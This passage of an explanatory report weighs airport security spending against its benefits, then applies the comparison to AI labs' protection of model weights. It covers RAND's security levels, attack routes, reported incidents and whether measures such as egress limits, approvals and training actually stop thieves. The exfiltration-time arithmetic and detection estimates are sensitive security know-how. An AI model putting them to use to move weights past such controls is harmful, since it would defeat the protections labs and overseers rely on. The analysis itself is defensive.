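For the checkpoint, including the officers who check travel documents, the inputs are as follows.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
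|---|---|---|
| Attack probability | 15 percent a year | Two attacks in 16 years, rounded up |
| Loss | $25 billion | A figure between the $2.5 billion cost of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and an upper bound of $50 billion |
| Risk reduction | 3.5 percentage points | Without these officers, the attacker's chance would rise from 6.9 to 10.4 percent |
| Cost | $900 million a year | About a quarter of a $3.5 billion budget |

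Stewart and Mueller count only a quarter of the budget, $900 million, as the cost of stopping bombers. They assign half of the budget to preventing hijackings and another quarter to deterring bombers. The benefit is 0.15 × $25 billion × 0.035, or about $131 million a year, so each dollar buys about 15 cents of protection. They accept anything above 33 cents, because they think modest risk aversion is tolerable when costs and benefits are so uncertain, but the checkpoint falls well short of that.

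The calculation assumes that officers catch 30 percent of bombers who reach the checkpoint. The same model gives the ratio for other detection rates.

| Officers catch | Annual benefit | Return on each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $38 million | 4 cents |
| 30 percent | $131 million | 15 cents |
| 80 percent | $317 million | 35 cents |
| 100 percent | $391 million | 43 cents |

In this model, even a perfect checkpoint would return less than half its cost, mainly because attacks are rare. Catching more mock bombs would not make screening look like a good investment.

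The probability of an attack is the hardest input to know, so in an earlier study, *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculated how often attacks would have to occur for defenses against hijacking to pay for themselves. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, would break even only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks a year. A light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would pay for itself with one attack every 200 years. With the 2018 figures, the checkpoint breaks even at about one bombing attempt a year.

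### The case against the calculation

Most of the model's probabilities are judgments. Stewart and Mueller say there is little data on how often each measure stops an attack, so they converted phrases such as "probably not" into percentages. For the checkpoint, they cite one outside estimate of about 50 percent and another of 75 to 85 percent from a former chief risk officer of the TSA. The leaked 2015 result suggests about 5 percent against a prepared tester.

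They answer that the result hardly depends on these numbers, because changing one usually moves the overall risk reduction by no more than four percentage points. But four points is a lot when the attacker's chance of success is only 6.9 percent. If officers caught nobody, for example, the overall risk reduction would fall from 93.1 to 90.1 percent, so the attacker's chance of success would rise to 9.9 percent, an increase of more than 40 percent.

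The errors could also all favor the attacker. Suppose an organization avoids detection before the airport, officers catch 5 percent of its bombers, and its bombs fail half as often as the model assumes. Its chance of success is then about 21 percent. Stewart and Mueller would reply that groups this capable are rare. Their 2013 study cites interviews and court records from Spain and Britain that show militants making mistakes and learning slowly.

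Other critics say that treating attacks as random events misses the main effect of security, which is to influence what attackers choose to do. In *Efficient aviation security*, a 2012 monograph from the research organization RAND, Morral and Frelinger argue that a measure's benefits depend on how it works with other measures and on how it shapes an adversary's choices, which they illustrate with air marshals. The 2018 study does consider some attackers who adapt. For instance, if an airport worker carries the bomb past the checkpoint, the attacker's chance of success rises to nearly one in nine. But the model still treats the number of attacks as fixed.

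This matters most when deciding whether to have a checkpoint at all. Suppose officers catch only 5 percent of bombers. At 0.15 attacks a year, the expected loss in the model is about $350 million a year. Without the checkpoint, each attack would have a 10.4 percent chance of success, and so an expected loss of $2.6 billion. The study assigns half of the budget, $1.75 billion, to bombings. That spending would pay for itself if closing the checkpoints raised the number of attacks to about 0.8 a year, or one every 15 months.

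With a detection rate of 30 percent, the break-even figure is almost the same, 0.77 attacks a year. A checkpoint that catches very few bombers can therefore be worth its cost if it deters enough others. Nobody knows whether closing checkpoints would cause a fivefold increase in attempts. Hijackings of US carriers fell by more than a factor of five when universal screening began in 1973, but cockpit doors were not reinforced then. The calculation also overstates the value of deterrence because it ignores attackers who would switch to other targets.

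Few critics of airport screening want to close the checkpoints, so the more practical question is how much to spend on them. Stewart and Mueller want cheaper screening and note that Australia and Denmark spend about half as much per passenger as the TSA does.

### What the count of guns shows

Supporters of screening can point to the weapons that officers find. In 2024, officers intercepted 6,678 guns at US checkpoints, about 94 percent of them loaded, according to TSA (2025). The total was 6,542 in 2022 and a record 6,737 in 2023. WPXI's *Police have responded to 5 separate calls about guns* (2026) reports that officers at Pittsburgh's airport had found 24 guns in 2026 as of November 11.

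Most of these travelers had probably forgotten their guns. A TSA spokesman told NewsNation that this is the most common excuse (*TSA says US on track to break records with firearms seized*). People caught with a gun have reason to say they forgot it, but many of the cases fit that explanation. Fortune (2023) describes a woman in Philadelphia who had packed snacks, medicine and a phone in her handbag and left a loaded handgun in it. Finding forgotten guns doesn't show that officers could find a bomb that someone has worked to conceal.

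The count also can't show how good officers are at finding even forgotten guns, because nobody knows how many they miss. Travelers brought about 7,400 guns to checkpoints in 2024 if officers found 90 percent of them, and about 13,400 if officers found half. A rise in the count could mean better screening, more passengers or more guns in circulation. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact attributed part of the recent increase to rising gun ownership.

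Finding guns still has some value, because a loaded gun in the cabin could go off by accident or its owner could use it in a quarrel. This benefit, which the bombing model leaves out, is a reason to keep metal detectors and X-ray machines, but it is little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

### When reassurance is worth paying for

Schneier defends some security theater in a 2007 essay on Schneier on Security. One of his examples is the tamper-resistant packaging that appeared on over-the-counter medicines in the 1980s after several highly publicized poisonings. A poisoner could still push a syringe through the seal, so the packaging offered little protection. But people were far more frightened than the risk warranted, and Schneier argues that the seals brought their fear closer to the actual risk. He also thought the soldiers with unloaded rifles were useless as security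 but probably the right way to persuade a nervous public to fly.

He is careful about the limits of this defense. Schneier, in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, writes that theater usually costs far more than it gains and can't replace real security. The argument needs four conditions:

- People are more afraid than the facts justify.
- Their fear does some harm that the measure will reduce.
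- The measure costs less than that harm.
- People don't end up feeling safer than they are.

The soldiers could have met all four in autumn 2001, because they were a temporary addition to existing screening. A permanent checkpoint with a budget of $3.5 billion a year is much harder to defend on these grounds.

Schneier doesn't measure buyers' fear before and after the seals appeared, so his example illustrates the argument without proving it. Glaskowsky noticed Schneier opening a sealed water bottle on stage while discussing the poisonings, apparently without making the connection. Glaskowsky took this as a sign that the caps work on Schneier too, but it might equally mean that Schneier had stopped thinking about poison and would have drunk from an unsealed bottle.

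By 2009 Schneier had a different remedy for exaggerated fear. "It's not security theater we need, it's direct appeals to our feelings," he wrote in *Beyond Security Theater*. He wanted leaders to calm people by behaving calmly themselves. That would avoid the cost and deception of security theater, but he offers no evidence that it would get frightened travelers back on planes.

### Travelers who drive instead

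Unjustified fear of flying can kill people, because driving the same distance is usually more dangerous. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated how many people died on US roads because travelers avoided planes after the attacks. They looked for a rise in road deaths after September 2001 that time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors could not explain. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks. The effect weakened over time, but they estimated that it killed up to 2,300 people in total, close to the number killed in the attacks.

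Another version of the study by Blalock and colleagues gives 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in all. The monthly figures differ by at most about 5 percent, so the estimate for late 2001 does not seem to depend much on the exact method.

Other researchers found a similar rise but doubted the explanation. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that 1,018 more people died on the roads in the three months after the attacks than earlier trends predicted, or 339 a month. Local roads accounted for 45 percent of the increase, more than any other type of road, but someone who drives from Boston to Washington instead of flying spends most of the trip on interstate highways. If none of the extra deaths on local roads came from people switching from flying to driving, at most about 560 of the 1,018 did.

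Stress could explain some of the rest. Discover describes research that found traffic deaths rose three days after terrorist attacks, and that accidents rose less after attacks that killed fewer people. One of the researchers suggested that people return to their routines before they have recovered, and noted that earlier work had linked stress to aggressive driving. More aggressive driving would raise deaths on local roads even if nobody changed their travel plans.

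The effect of security on road deaths depends on why people switched to driving. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005) that they were either afraid to fly or "discouraged by the security hassles." If they were afraid, visible security may have saved lives. If all 327 deaths a month came from frightened travelers, and the soldiers at the airports persuaded another tenth of them to fly, that would have saved about 33 lives a month. But if long lines made people drive instead, more security would have added to the deaths. The monthly totals don't separate the two groups.

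Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that the second group alone accounts for 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because delays and added costs from new airport security lead many people to drive on short trips. By comparison, if a bombed airliner carries 300 people, Stewart and Mueller's figures imply that the checkpoint saves about 1.6 lives a year by stopping bombers (0.15 × 0.035 × 300). If closing the checkpoint would also raise the number of attacks to 0.8 a year, it saves about 22 lives a year.

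By those numbers, the inconvenience of airport security kills far more people than the checkpoint saves from bombs. That conclusion is tentative because the 500 deaths come from a single study of then-new procedures, and the Michigan findings suggest it is easy to attribute too many road deaths to canceled flights. The comparison also leaves out hijackings. But even if the true number of deaths were 50, shortening the lines could save more lives than catching a few more bombers. Effective measures can lead people to drive just as useless ones can, since travelers base that decision on the wait rather than on what the screening achieves.

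### Money and time

Stewart and Mueller count only what the TSA spends on the checkpoint, and leave out the time that people who still fly spend waiting. If screening takes ten minutes for each of about 657 million passengers a year, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the lost time is worth about $3.3 billion, nearly as much as the checkpoint's budget.

Money spent on a weak measure also can't be spent on a better one. In the 2018 study, air marshals return two cents on the dollar and behavior detection five cents, while the joint task forces of the FBI and local police return 69 cents. Schneier's *Cost/Benefit Analysis of Airline Security* quotes an earlier assessment in which air marshals cost $180 million per life saved and reinforced cockpit doors cost $800,000. US regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

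These figures are averages, and moving money helps only if the next dollar does as much good as the ones before it. The doors are already in place, so buying more would achieve nothing. Police task forces might also run out of plots to find. But the gap between two cents and 69 is wide enough that some of the air marshals' budget would probably do more good elsewhere, even if the model's inputs are badly wrong.

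### Does false reassurance make people careless?

Security theater might also do harm by making people less watchful. Passengers and crew have stopped bombers, including Reid, before. Stewart and Mueller give passengers a 25 percent chance of foiling an attack. If misplaced confidence cut that to 5 percent, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 6.9 to 8.8 percent. A new measure that reassured people this much would have to stop about 21 percent of bombers just to make up for the loss.

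The calculation shows how much harm carelessness would do, but not that it happens. Stewart and Mueller suggest that passengers who know an air marshal is aboard may be less willing to tackle a bomber, and they ask whether screeners work less hard when behavior detection officers are nearby. They have no data on either. Schneier's audience was also making a prediction when it warned that people would go on feeling safe after a threat had grown.

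The road-death studies do measure behavior, but only in people who were frightened, stressed or annoyed. If the switch to driving was real, the studies show that feelings about flying affect how people travel. They don't show whether unwarranted calm makes a passenger ignore a suspicious bag.

The 2015 leak offers a way to test whether confidence in checkpoints makes passengers careless. Travelers learned that checkpoints were much weaker than most had probably assumed, but the checkpoints themselves were the same the next day. Researchers could compare how often passengers reported suspicious bags or behavior in the weeks before and after June 1, 2015. If confidence had been making them careless, reports should have risen, at least at first. News about terrorism can also raise reports, so the comparison would need a control, such as reports from train stations, where passengers don't go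 through TSA checkpoints.

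## What would it take to protect an AI company's model weights?

A model's weights are stored in one or more very large files. RAND (2024) sorted the people who might steal them into five classes and described the security that would stop each class. Later writers on the subject mostly use RAND's scale.

### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model takes a lot of computing, data and expertise, but running a finished one is cheap. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. In 2024 it estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because more employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer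 it from the weights.

A thief who steals the weights also escapes the developer's controls, because a company can filter requests, keep records and close accounts only on its own systems. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had two models with identical weights. Fable 5 was generally available behind broad filters, while only invited organizations could use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own report. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have had Mythos 5.

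The most valuable weights may belong to models that the public can't use. That same month, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Companies also keep versions without safeguards for testing and research, as *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, points out.

An attacker can get some of a model's abilities more cheaply by collecting its answers and training another model on them than by stealing its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that such imitations will sometimes fall short, so attackers will still want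 the real weights. Anthropic's August report says theft becomes more attractive as companies block other ways to get a model's abilities.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks companies can protect weights even if they can't protect much else. The files are terabytes in size, and few people, even researchers, need to handle them directly. Copying two terabytes out through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take 23 days, though at 100 megabytes a second it would take less than six hours. Training methods are harder to protect because an employee can memorize them.

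### The ways in

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Most of them come down to five routes:

- remote intrusion, in which the attacker exploits a software flaw to run code on the company's machines
- stolen credentials, such as a password that an employee gives away to an impostor
- staff who take a bribe, give in to threats, or joined the company in order to steal
- suppliers of software, equipment or services
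- physical access to a data center, an office or an employee's device

The rest include eavesdropping, attacks through the model itself, and copies of the weights that someone left in a less secure place.

Attackers often combine routes. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company was keeping from the public. The contractors could use the models but could not copy their weights.

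RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. The front desk and the loading dock posed the same problem, but here there are more routes to protect. Suppose each of five routes has a 95 percent chance of holding against a particular attacker. If they fail independently, an attacker who tries all five has a 23 percent chance of getting in. The same arithmetic helps screeners at a checkpoint, who get a chance to catch each member of a team, but here it helps the attacker, who needs only one route to work. The attacker may also be able to try again, since a hacker working from abroad risks much less by failing than someone carrying a bomb.

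### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories one for one, and each level requires all the measures from the lower ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
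| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, a program against insider threats |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
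| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

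RAND based the levels on expert judgment. It interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. RAND generally placed a security measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it protects against, then revised the lists of measures in further rounds with the experts.

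RAND backed this with evidence by looking for real cases of every attack, and it found them for the vast majority. But nobody has counted how often attackers break into companies at SL2 or SL3, so the levels have no failure rate like the one a covert test gives, and "likely" has no number attached. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

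RAND's rule about layers depends on a judgment about whether the layers are independent. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of beating each layer, he gets through two of them 9 percent of the time, four 0.8 percent of the time, and eight about once in 15,000 attempts. Those figures no longer hold if the layers share a weakness. For example, if one administrator can switch off all of the layers, an attacker who compromises that administrator doesn't have to beat each layer separately.

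### Where the developers say they stand

Anthropic has published the most specific claims. In its February 2026 risk report, it said it had built its security program to protect the weights of its more capable models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. It wrote that stopping states and sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." According to the blog, the August report still excluded insiders and states, and added that no leading developer met the higher standard of protecting against them.

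Anthropic calls this tier of protection ASL-3, which resembles RAND's SL3 in name but covers fewer insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic's definition of sophisticated includes any insider who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim to stop a disgruntled engineer with that access, whom SL3 would cover, although a second employee has to approve access to weights. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

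In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aimed to complete a strong majority of the security improvements on a list by July 1, 2027. It also thought AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, so the improvements may come after the company most needs them. Anthropic had postponed the first phase of its more ambitious security research from May to September 2026 to concentrate on that list. It doubted that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires, would be feasible within one to two years.

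Competition is part of the reason AI companies are slow to tighten security. Brundage writes that strict security slows research and annoys researchers, who can leave for a rival. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the safety policy the company rewrote in February 2026, says Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments, such as meeting a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. That may be a fair account of the incentives, but it makes Anthropic's promise to customers depend on what other companies do.

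The other developers' positions are less clear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of 12 companies' policies covered the security of weights, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies describe what companies intend to do, so the count doesn't show what security any of them had achieved.

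OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its highest level of dangerous capability, whether or not it releases them. This requirement could soon have applied to Astra, then OpenAI's next model. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the details of the extra security are vague or missing.

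That essay puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It cites no tests for the rating, so it is best read as an informed outsider's estimate. It notes that a few of Anthropic's controls come closer to SL4, but it also lists two lapses in spring 2026, when the company exposed information about an unreleased model through a badly configured website system and then accidentally published some of its source code. Neither lapse exposed weights, but both count against the company because RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that more advanced measures depend on sound basic security.

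*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It concludes that AI labs face threats from states that no company can handle alone. It lists protocols for auditing and verifying AI companies' security among the most important tasks still to do. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, as the paper discloses. Their interest is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, also says it can't yet keep out a determined state.

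### How far the airport comparison goes

Attackers adapt to defenses at AI labs as they do at airports. A spy who finds the network well defended can approach a contractor, much as plotters moved from box cutters to shoes and then to liquids. Known thefts are also rare. In 2024 RAND could point to only one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press stories about models from Meta and Mistral. Much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic's August report describes ten controls on weights, but the company blacked out its caveats on six and didn't say which six.

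The theft of model weights is harder to notice than the bombing of an airliner, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anthropic learned of its contractors' access to Mythos Preview from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then shut the contractors out within 90 minutes.

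A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of good security at a lab than at an airport. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in any year and would discover one theft in four. It would still have a 95 percent chance of finishing the year with no known theft. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the law treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, but companies can report only the thefts they detect.

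Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. After the 2015 tests, the TSA could retrain its officers, and any benefit went to the next year's travelers. A lab that improves its security after a theft protects only its later models. The commercial loss may fade quickly, since Brundage judged in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model. But if the model can help someone make a weapon, the stolen copy remains just as dangerous, at least until defenses against that weapon improve.

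Having few targets helps both defenders and attackers. Schneier's objection that no government can guard five million commercial buildings hardly applies to the data centers of a few rich companies. But a state trying to steal the weights can also concentrate its effort on those data centers. Brundage cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, and expects leading models to cost more than that to train. If several companies have similar models, a thief can target the company with the weakest security, so one company's improvements may only send the thief to another. The number of places to defend is also growing, because companies keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

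Unlike airport screening, none of this happens in front of the public. An AI company needs to reassure governments and its own customers, investors and staff, most of whom see documents rather than guards. Anthropic says its program broadly follows established standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Customers can ask for an attestation under such a standard, a statement by the company or its auditor that certain controls are in place. Investors have a great deal at stake, since a March 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

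Staff put up with the inconvenience of security, as airport passengers do, and some of them could also steal the weights. Anthropic gives all its full-time employees the unredacted version of its roadmap. Governments can demand answers but don't always get them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its 2026 security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

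## Which AI lab security measures risk becoming performative?

Whether a security measure at an AI lab is theater depends on which attacker the company claims it stops. A locked door is good protection against a burglar, but it becomes theater if the company presents it as a defense against hackers in another country. A measure becomes performative when a company keeps it mainly for customers, investors or regulators, regardless of its effect on attackers.

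*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that companies already do something similar when they vouch for how their models behave. Current training and testing methods can't guarantee that a model is safe, so, the paper argues, companies use routines that manage public unease. It doesn't discuss stolen weights or measure whether the routines reassure anyone. But outsiders rarely see thefts, so they also have to judge protection against theft mostly by visible routines.

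Most of the examples below come from Anthropic because it has published the most detail. That makes it easier to criticize than its competitors, but doesn't mean its security is worse.

### Compliance certificates

Customers who ask about security often get a list of certificates. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, the protection tier it now uses for its more capable models, lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and two others. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor checks whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an auditor checks that the company has a system for assessing and managing its own risks.

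Such audits can catch ordinary neglect, such as accounts that stay active after their owners leave. Fixing such neglect helps against amateurs and criminals looking for an easy target. But neither standard requires the auditor to show that the controls would hold against state hackers. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic listed SOC 2 compliance under ASL-2, the lower tier, meant to stop "most opportunistic attackers."

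Auditors also work from samples. Suppose 2 percent of the year's grants of access to sensitive systems broke the company's rules, and the auditor examines 25 grants chosen at random. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of the 25 broke the rules, and an attacker may need only one grant that did.

A certificate would be better evidence if it covered the systems that hold the weights and came with the results of a test simulating a specified type of attacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for more than certificates, including independent tests by expert red teams. The company also reports that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improvement. An audit that changes the design is more persuasive than one that only produces a certificate, though Anthropic didn't publish the suggestions.

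### Phishing training

In a phishing attack, someone sends an employee a deceptive message to get them to click a link, give away a password or install malicious software. Many companies send their staff fake phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Training is easy to document, and organizations adopt it partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard included mandatory security training for all employees.

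The best evidence on whether phishing training works comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight monthly campaigns of simulated phishing messages sent to 19,789 employees. The medical center randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups got different kinds of training when they clicked on a link, and the fifth saw only an error page.

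Employees in the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. After adjusting for the message and other factors, the researchers estimated that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 percent. The message mattered far more, as these four of the ten show.

| Subject of the fake message | Clicked, no training | Clicked, the four trained groups |
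|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6 percent | 1.5 to 2.4 percent |
| Building evacuation | 11.7 percent | 8.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 percent | 16.4 to 20.1 percent |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 percent | 29.9 to 32.0 percent |

Over the eight months, 56 percent of the employees clicked at least once. The medical center also required a separate annual security course, and employees who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it long before.

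The effect is small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who got one but didn't finish it. That may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish lessons.

An attacker can write to many employees and needs only one of them to click. If each of 20 employees has a 10 percent chance of clicking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 88 percent. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to 82 percent.

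The trial took place at one health care organization, and AI researchers may be harder to fool than hospital staff. It also counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and it didn't measure whether training made people report suspicious messages sooner. Quick reports could let a security team block an attack after the first click, so a lab that wants to justify its staff training should compare how quickly trained and untrained staff report these messages.

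Ho and colleagues suggest that money spent on technical defenses, such as hardware keys for logging in, may do more good than money spent on training. A modern hardware key works only with the genuine website, so a thief can't log in with just the password an employee typed into a fake page. Anthropic says it uses hardware keys. It also allows only approved programs to run on staff devices, which helps when a phishing link leads to malicious software. Both measures still work after an employee has made a mistake. Training alone is a poor defense against phishing, and a company that cites its training completion rate as evidence of protection is being performative.

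### Guarded doors and badges

Visitors to an AI company first notice the guards and badge readers, which can stop someone from stealing a laptop or planting a listening device. Anthropic's report lists both among the physical attacks the company considered, along with the coercion of employees. It describes layered office security, monitoring and guest procedures.

Office guards can't stop an attacker who logs in from abroad. The model weights are also usually in a data center rather than in the office, and the data center often belongs to another company. The data center's guards matter more, but the AI company doesn't employ them and visitors to its office never meet them.

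In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned regular sweeps of its premises for intruders and surveillance devices, and tests in which people would try to get past its physical security. The 2025 report gives no results from such tests. A useful test would have the tester get inside, sit down at a desk, connect to the office network and try to reach the weights. If he gets no further than he would from a café, the guards protect people and equipment but add little to the security of the weights. If he does get further, the company has to fix its network as well as its physical security.

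### Staff vetting and confidentiality rules

Outsiders usually learn only that a company checks its staff and makes them sign confidentiality agreements. A background check can exclude someone with a relevant criminal record or a false résumé, but it won't catch a person with a clean past who later takes a bribe. Airports' checks on their workers have the same weakness. A private company also can't search intelligence files for suspected foreign agents. Gekker and colleagues include vetting suited to sensitive AI work among the arrangements that governments and companies still need to build.

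Reducing the number of people with access may help more than vetting them better. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, a figure invented to help compare the two approaches.

| People with access | Vetting | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | Halves each person's risk | 39 percent |
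| 50 | Ordinary | 5 percent |

In 2024, Anthropic planned to set separate permissions for each role and to provide research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Outsiders could judge such a program better if the company published how many people can still access the weights and whether that number is falling.

A confidentiality agreement gives the company grounds to sue, which may deter an employee who wants to keep a career in the industry. It is a weak deterrent for someone who plans to leave the country, and it doesn't prevent copying. It can also harm security if staff think it forbids them to report a weakness. In March 2026 Anthropic updated its policy on reporting violations of its safety commitments, adding more channels for reports and a way to ask informal questions. If staff trust such a policy enough to use it, it helps keep confidentiality rules from protecting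 the company's image while harming its security.

### Two-person approval

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. These controls obstruct a thief who has taken over one account, and a dishonest employee who would have to explain the request to a colleague. They don't stop two people who collude, or a hacker who exploits a flaw in the software underneath the approval system.

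How much a second approval helps depends on how carefully the second person looks. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over any particular employee's account. If he must take over two accounts, and the chances are independent, he succeeds 0.25 percent of the time. But he may need only one account and a believable excuse for a colleague to approve his request. If busy colleagues approve 80 percent of such requests, his chance is 4 percent, only slightly lower than the 5 percent he would have without a second approval.

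The company could test its approval system by having trusted employees submit access requests with bad reasons and counting how many are approved. As at airports, the approvers mustn't be able to recognize the tests. The company should also count how often someone gets access without going through the system. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, without saying which controls had them.

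### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are large files, so a company can make them hard to steal by restricting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Outsiders who know the limit can check this measure by calculating the time needed to copy the weights out, which is their size divided by the total rate at which data can leave.

Transferring one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Compression shortens both times. Developers often store each number in a model with 16 bits, and a thief who rounds each number to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse but is still useful.

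Exceptions can matter even more, because a thief will look for the fastest way out. The table compares a strict limit with two alternatives, one with 20 separate exits that each have their own limit and one with an exempt connection for moving large files.

| Ways out | Total rate | One terabyte | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit with a strict limit | 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 29 days |
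| 20 exits with the same limit each | 2 megabytes a second | 6 days | 35 hours |
| One exit with a loose limit | 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| One exempt connection | 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |

Some exceptions to limits on outgoing data are hard to avoid. A company has to send a copy of the weights to every new data center that will run the model. It also has to let the model's answers out. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 words a second, at about six bytes a word, the answers total 3 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would get a terabyte out in about four days.

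Slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices the theft before the copying is finished. If monitoring has a 5 percent chance of detecting the copying each day, it will almost certainly catch a thief who needs 116 days. It will catch one who needs 29 days about 77 percent of the time, and one who needs 28 hours only about 6 percent of the time.

When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and did not state the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which is a benefit in itself.

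If the limits get that low, they could be among the few measures that work against a state, because they don't depend on how the attacker got in. They would still fail against someone who can change the limit, carry out a disk or find a copy stored elsewhere. To test them, a company could place a dummy file as large as the real weights in the protected area, have a red team try to get it out, and measure how much of it got out and how long it took for someone to notice. Outsiders learn very little from a company's claim that it limits outbound data unless it also publishes at least the minimum time needed to copy the weights out, counting every exit.

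### Hardware-protected computing

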